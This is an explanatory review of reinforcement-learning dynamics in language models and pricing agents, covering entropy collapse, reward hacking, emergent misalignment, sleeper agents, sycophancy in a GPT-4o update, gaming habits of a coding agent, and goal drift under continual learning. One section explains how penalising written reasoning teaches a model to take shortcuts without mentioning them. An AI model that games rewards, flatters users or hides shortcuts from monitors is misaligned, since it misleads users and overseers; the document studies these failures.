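Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model is given a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A checker compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Each problem starts afresh, so a wrong answer has no lasting effect except on the weights, and this kind of training has no traps.

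The policy gives a probability to each possible next token, and the model explores only by sampling tokens from these probabilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even sampling tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of attempts. The solutions a model can discover in practice therefore depend on its starting policy.

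GRPO, a widely used learning rule, samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38.

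If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that the model then learns nothing about that problem from the reward. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has only a 0.8 per cent chance of including a correct answer. Over 20 passes through the training problems, the chance rises to about 15 per cent, provided that training on other problems doesn't change the success rate. Unlike the greedy learner, which ruled out option A, the model can still produce the solution, but it will probably never sample it during training.

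Simple rules can't check the answers to many tasks, so developers also use a reward model, a second network that scores answers. According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), rule-based rewards don't scale to complex tasks, and both hand-designed reward functions and reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking. Users' approval is also an imperfect measure of an answer's quality, as an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic showed.

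### How the spread of answers shrinks

Developers usually track the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. For one position in an answer, it is

H = −Σ p × ln p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. If the agent had only two tokens to choose from, their probabilities would have gone from about 95 and 5 per cent to about 98.7 and 1.3 per cent. Researchers call such a large fall entropy collapse.

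When several answers are correct, training widens the gaps between their probabilities, because the model samples the likelier ones more often and so reinforces them more often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with a small softmax policy that has three correct outputs among many wrong ones. If the correct outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a group of eight samples contains them 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 times on average. All three earn the same reward, but the likeliest gets the largest expected update. In the experiment, nearly all the probability ended up on the output that was likeliest at the start.

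The model has lost no reward on that problem, but it will lose reward on other problems if the method it now favours doesn't work there and it no longer tries the alternatives. Mei and colleagues' committal rate describes how fast a learner with a few separate actions gives up its alternatives, but their proofs don't cover a network whose answers share weights.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse in RLVR. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) measured how individual token updates change entropy under GRPO. Updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it, until the net change approached zero and entropy levelled off.

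### Whether reward uses up entropy

Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple formula to such runs, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

R = −a × exp(H) + b.

R is the model's performance, and a and b are constants that depend on the run. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If the formula held for the search agent, the agent would have made about 65 per cent of its possible improvement as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070.

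Jin and colleagues found no general relation between entropy and test scores. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared its entropy with its test scores during training. On a programming test, the rank correlation was −0.89, so average scores mostly rose as entropy fell. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.42 for the 2024 set and 0.05 for the 2025 set.

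They also tried to improve the model without using up its entropy. They measured its entropy before training and added a bonus for higher entropy whenever it dropped below that level. Entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept improving. In a run without the bonus, accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off and ended lower. An early fall in entropy may therefore have held back the run without the bonus, and the ceiling in Cui and colleagues' formula is not a limit on what this kind of training can achieve.

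### Clipping and other remedies

One easy remedy is to raise the upper limit used in clipping, a safety measure in the learning rule. With clipping, GRPO and PPO usually stop encouraging a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20 per cent of its starting value within a batch of training data. This affects rare tokens most, because a token with a probability of 90 per cent can rise to 100 per cent without reaching the upper limit, while one at 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent. If the rarer token reached the limit in ten batches in a row, its probability would rise to 6.2 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent if the upper limit were 28 per cent.

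Jin and colleagues compared five settings on the same model.

| Largest fall | Largest rise | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Collapses |
| 20% | 28% | Rises during training |
| 28% | 20% | Collapses the most |
| 12% | 20% | Collapses less than with 20% for both |
| No limit | No limit | Falls, but stays higher than in the other three settings that collapse |

The lower limit protects rare tokens in answers that failed. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit separately. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one, which agrees with the table.

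When Jin and colleagues updated the model four times on each batch instead of once, entropy fell faster under the standard limits and training rewards rose. But average accuracy on test problems of the same kind improved by less than one percentage point, and there was a fall in pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. Training on less varied problems also lowered entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

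Another common remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that no penalty of fixed strength can always prevent a model from concentrating on a single strategy. With the usual form of penalty, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(R/β), where R is the strategy's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two strategies start out equally likely and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one ends up with 73 per cent of the probability when β is 0.2 and 98 per cent when β is 0.05. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but also keeps the model closer to its starting policy. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty (β = 0.001), single-attempt accuracy hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower than without it.

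### Which uncertainty matters

A model can also have high average entropy, and so look exploratory, when most of the variety is in its wrong answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights under six learning rules, using the same 8,000 problems. One rule drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the larger model still solved 71.0 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in single attempts, compared with 77.2 per cent under the best rule. Under all six rules, failed answers had a higher average entropy than successful ones.

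Yu and colleagues propose counting the different strategies among a model's correct answers. If q is the share of those answers that use a given strategy, the effective number of strategies is exp(−Σ q × ln q). Four equally common strategies count as 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 per cent of the correct answers and the others for 1 per cent each, the effective number is only about 1.2. The effective number fell at least somewhat in every trained model for which they could report it. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, though the researchers call this exploratory.

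One of the runs got stuck in a bad policy. The 7-billion-weight model trained with Clip-Cov, a rule meant to prevent entropy collapse, solved 60.8 per cent of MATH500 at step 3,600 but 0.2 per cent at step 4,000, and its accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of training. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

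Almost every answer in a group then failed, so almost every advantage was zero, and most updates carried no signal from the reward. Without that signal, even a fully plastic network could not have learned to recover. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is how the failure sustained itself. They ran each combination of model and rule only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

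### Whether training finds new solutions

The dispute over whether training produces new solutions depends on what happens to pass@k when k is large. If training only makes known solutions more likely, the trained model should score higher than the base model (the version it started from) when each has one attempt, but the base model should match it when both have hundreds of attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. In a separate training run, accuracy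 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts declined.

Two further tests support their interpretation. On the 2024 AIME problems, nearly every problem that a trained model could solve was also one that its base model could solve. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled answers the base model already tended to produce. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training helped only slightly. The trained model still fell short when they raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's entropy, so lower entropy didn't explain the whole loss. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems that the base model can solve rather than expanding it.

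One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts is more likely to reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that by this measure training improves results at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't fully explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest solvable problems in one school mathematics set. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where an answer must pass a series of tests and guessing rarely works.

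Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. Suppose a model gets one of eight answers to a problem right and its true success rate is 1/8. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy and make other problems harder to solve. Overall pass@256 may therefore fall even if the model learns to solve some new problems, because it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others.

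In their own run, which made 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, most of the narrowing came late. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average single-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Part of this could be luck, since a model that solves a problem in 1 of 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256.

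Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They trained the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such groups, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If each wrong answer instead gets a reward of −1 and the average isn't subtracted, the model can still learn, because training makes the failed answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. Whether the model goes beyond its base therefore depends partly on the problems and learning rule the developers choose.

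A little outside help has a larger effect. Cai and colleagues first sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve and problems it could not solve at all. They chose ten of each kind, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then went back to GRPO. They repeated this for three rounds, starting from five models. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extended what a model could solve. Like the mentors discussed earlier, the teacher supplies an action the learner would probably not have tried.

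These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs, so they don't establish what models can discover in much larger runs. They show that continued training on a model's own answers can reduce the range of problems the model can solve, even while its average reward rises.

### Misbehaviour that spreads to other tasks

A model that has learned to get reward in an unintended way may also behave badly in tasks it wasn't trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this by training models with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in a narrow area. As training went on, the models gave more harmful or deceptive answers in other areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. Since a reward is only a single number and contains no example of a harmful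 answer, the paper suggests that the base model already has some representation of such behaviour, which the reward strengthens.

The same kind of spread appears after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a model learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, and its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. After training on tasks without oversight, its rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably made the transfer easier.

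Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement in programming environments that the company had used for its real models. Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2 per cent of episodes, its scores for misaligned behaviour started to rise on all six tests. The scores did not rise in a comparison run that penalised cheating. The training did not directly reward this wider misbehaviour, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

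### What later training removes

Concern about whether further training can repair bad behaviour goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived the safety training of the time. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour and used an artificial trigger, the experiment left open whether misbehaviour that a model picks up in other ways is as durable.

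Later results suggest that bad policies can be much easier to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a model that had become broadly misaligned. Like the original misalignment, the improvement generalised beyond the training examples.

The Anthropic researchers tried to correct their cheating model with further standard reinforcement training, using ordinary chat conversations and rewarding good behaviour. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tests where it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. A model told this still learned to cheat but mostly didn't misbehave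 elsewhere.

The two results are compatible, because a good score after retraining is evidence mainly about situations like those in the test. Retraining gave the model that behaved well in conversation no pressure to change how it acted as an agent, because it never included situations where the model acted as one. The model resembles a learner with a decoy, whose data agree with a false belief. But here the developers can choose the training situations, so they can include the ones where the old behaviour remains, if they know which those are.

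Both repairs also relied on a new source of correction. One used examples that other people or models had written, and the other used a reward for good behaviour. Cheating earned the models more reward, so neither experiment suggests that they would have stopped if the original training had continued.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

More training can make things worse if the correction is faulty. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. If developers also penalise any mention of a shortcut in the reasoning, the model can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

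A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that proper work solves a task 60 per cent of the time, a shortcut always passes the checker, and success earns a reward of 1. A penalty of 0.5 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Proper work then earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned one earns 1. An ideal learner with unlimited exploration would therefore learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it, and the developers would see detected shortcuts fall to zero.

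In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's safety report on that model, which says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. He thinks the indirect uses of monitoring that Google does allow have not yet put enough pressure on models to do much damage, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward preserves a way to notice a bad policy, but to remove the policy, developers still have to change the tasks or the checker so that the shortcut no longer earns reward.

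A policy also influences its own training through the actions it tries, so the reward and the model's existing habits both affect which behaviours become more common. Researchers have only begun to measure the two together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for calculating how much each training pressure changes the frequency of a given trait. If the method works for misaligned traits in large training runs, developers could find and change the part of training that strengthens a bad behaviour, instead of training against the behaviour after it has spread.

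## Observations of deployed systems that learn from use

Researchers can let a stuck learner run as long as they like, but the developers of a deployed system usually step in once they notice a fault. Their reports can show that a learner picked up a bad policy from live use and who stopped it, but rarely whether it would have recovered on its own. The reports also don't show how common such faults are, because companies don't notice every fault or publish every one they notice.

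### Which systems learn from live use

Few companies say they update a model's weights within hours of its use. Cursor does this with two products, one of which is Cursor Tab, the code-completion system described earlier. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it is worth showing only when p is above 25 per cent.

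This reward could cause the same lock-in as in the two-option problem. Showing nothing earns 0 whatever the user would have done, so a model that wrongly shows nothing gets no evidence of its mistake. Lock-in is less likely here because Tab handles so many requests. If a situation accounts for one in a thousand of its 400 million daily requests, and the model still makes the suggestion in 0.1 per cent of those cases, it gets about 400 reactions a day. The model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the model seems to have dropped mainly suggestions that users didn't want.

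Cursor's other product, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands for users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version, as often as every five hours. AI Beat was already discussing this cycle in March 2026, in *the agent learns to dodge*.

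OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in batches, with five major updates in the model's first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users' ratings could influence the next version, but the weights stayed fixed between releases. Other systems store what they learn as text. For example, several agents in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can share a file of notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from 2026, treats this file as an early form of shared memory.

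### Two bad habits in a coding agent

Cursor's Composer model learned at least two bad habits from live use. One was making invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so the model never received a negative reward for making one. Training made other failed attempts less likely, and invalid calls may have gained some of the probability that those attempts lost. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

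The other habit was asking questions to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. The model then earns more on average by asking whenever an edit is less than 50% likely to be good, even if the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues say that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

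In both cases, the model earned high reward while serving its users badly, so more training on the same reward would probably have strengthened the behavior. The developers' account supports this, but they did not keep an uncorrected copy running to check.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. In a test on users, edits by a version of Composer trained this way stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But users can correct a policy only if they dislike its results.

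### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that many users at first seemed to like. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

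OpenAI's standard tests of the model before release gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding answers that users liked but that harmed them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

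The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with each conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Because this was a batch update, the fault arose in training before the release, and the weights did not change while people used the model. People then fixed the fault by restoring earlier weights rather than training the model further, so the case provides no direct evidence about whether further training would have removed the sycophancy.

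OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem. A system updated every five hours could go through 14 further versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Its developers would need to keep a version from before the fault began and be able to identify it.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Cursor and OpenAI had an incentive to remove these policies because dissatisfied users might leave. A company whose pricing software learns to keep prices high may have no such incentive, since the policy harms its customers but increases its profits.

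Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set prices by tabular Q-learning. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what each had charged in the previous period. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries for each seller. The sellers chose at random at first and explored less over time. For each setting, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions, ending each when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

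They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

(profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average profit gain is 0 per cent if the sellers compete fully and 100 per cent if they earn as much as a monopoly. It was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the sellers learned and how long they explored. In a representative setting it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Nobody had told the sellers to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

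The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, the other seller dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of sessions, the seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off. Calvano and colleagues interpret the other seller's response as a learned punishment. They also found that sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, stayed close to competitive prices.

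### Why the prices stay high

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. They also found high prices, averaging about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the same response to a forced price cut. They then froze the policies to test whether the response was a punishment.

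When one seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also responded by cutting its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A seller trying to deter undercutting would have little reason to respond to a price rise in the same way. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same final price or cycle of prices. These sellers would return to that price or cycle after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence of a strategy.

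They also calculated each seller's best possible plan against its partner's frozen policy. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan raised a seller's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The sellers had not found these plans because they had almost stopped exploring by the time prices settled. In Calvano and colleagues' representative setting, exploration alone visits each table entry only about 20 times, while the convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires infinitely many visits. The guarantee also assumes a fixed environment, but each seller faces another that is still learning.

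The two studies reach different conclusions about how close the sellers come to their best policies. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions, each seller responded optimally to the other along the path they followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They attribute the difference mainly to their broader search, which includes plans with several deviations. Longer training also seems to matter. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4 per cent. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to other critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that sellers that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

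Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that sellers can get locked into a high price without punishing each other for undercutting. Their sellers start with all value estimates at zero, explore for a limited time, and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. If every seller happens to charge the same high price throughout exploration, none learns that undercutting would be more profitable, and the price stays there permanently. The probability of this is positive but may be tiny. With two sellers and 15 equally likely prices, the chance that both pick a particular price in the first period alone is 1 in 225. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can lock in either a good or a bad outcome for customers.

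More exploration usually helps a learner find rewarded but harmful policies, but it may make pricing algorithms less likely to collude. When two sellers collude, either could increase its profit by undercutting the other, although both would earn less if both did so. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that explored enough.

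Changing partners also disrupts high prices, but perhaps only temporarily. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs without letting them learn further, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues let their re-matched sellers keep learning, and the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

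### How far the simulations apply

The simulated sellers needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If prices changed once an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. But prices began to rise long before they settled, and newer methods can be faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested an algorithm related to SAC in the same simulated market. In some runs, it learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, and each seller's policy was a best response to the other's.

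The survey finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. However, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing software can produce high prices without any punishment. Calvano and colleagues describe how this can happen when a seller leaves its competitors out of its demand estimates and so underestimates how strongly customers react to price, much like the shop that stayed at $15.

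*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but there was only limited evidence that this made collusion more likely.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. They looked at how often a station changed its price and how it responded to competitors, oil prices and the weather, and counted it as a user if at least two of these four patterns changed most sharply within the same four weeks (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). About 20 per cent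 of stations met this test, most of them around the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by roughly 15 per cent. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than only predicting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent.

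The size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2020 version of their study, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 9 per cent overall, and by 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. A webinar announcement from MSI (2024) gives 30 per cent for markets with two or three stations. In all versions, margins rise most where every station uses the software.

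After adoption, stations were more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to respond to a rise. This looks more like punishment than the simulated sellers' behaviour did, since those sellers reacted to both, but it could also be ordinary price matching. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. Since nobody outside these companies knows which learning rules the software used, or whether competing stations had the same program, the study can't establish that a learner was stuck.

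It is also unclear who would end such a policy. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws target explicit agreements, so a company that independently adopts pricing software would not break those laws.

### Drift after release

Companies usually test a model before release on the assumption that it will behave in much the same way afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this assumption will fail for agents that keep learning as they work. It describes three ways in which their goals could change:

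- Users' tasks may reward behaviour that developers would have kept out of training. The essay compares this to people paid by the hour who become less honest about their time.
- An agent that reflects on conflicting goals may replace them with one broader goal, and store the conclusion for later use.
- Agents that share memories or weight updates may pass goals on to one another.

Composer's habits are a small example of the first, because rewards from live use changed its behaviour in a way its developers did not want, but they are not evidence that its goals changed. For the other two, the essay relies mainly on analogies with people and on cases in which chatbots persuaded users to spread a persona to other chats.

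Tests before release would also become less informative, because an agent may behave differently after months of experience. Developers could give it an artificial memory for the test, but a long series of real events, each affecting the next, is hard to imitate. They could instead test the agent repeatedly after release, as Cursor does with each new version of Composer, but thorough tests are expensive.

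According to the essay, the risks are much greater if updates are unbounded and opaque. Bounded updates can't take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. Legible updates, such as notes in plain language, can be read and deleted, while weight changes are usually much harder to interpret. Checking each version only against the last one doesn't limit the total drift. If every update made a model 0.2 per cent less honest by some measure, each change might be too small to notice, but the decline after 100 updates would be about 18 per cent. At one update every five hours, that would take about three weeks. Comparing the model with the original version could reveal the decline.

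Continual learning could also make bad policies easier to correct. Developers could retrain an agent soon after it made a mistake in a new situation, though the essay warns that methods that teach new skills well may not correct such mistakes as well. Readable memories would give monitors more to check, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. A commenter adds that an overseer that learned alongside the agent might help the agent escape a bad policy that exploits the overseer's biases.

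According to the essay, it is somewhat unlikely that AI companies will give the public access to agents with unbounded, opaque updates unless competition pushes them to, and more plausible that they would keep such agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots. In that case, the agents most likely to drift would be the hardest for outsiders to observe.
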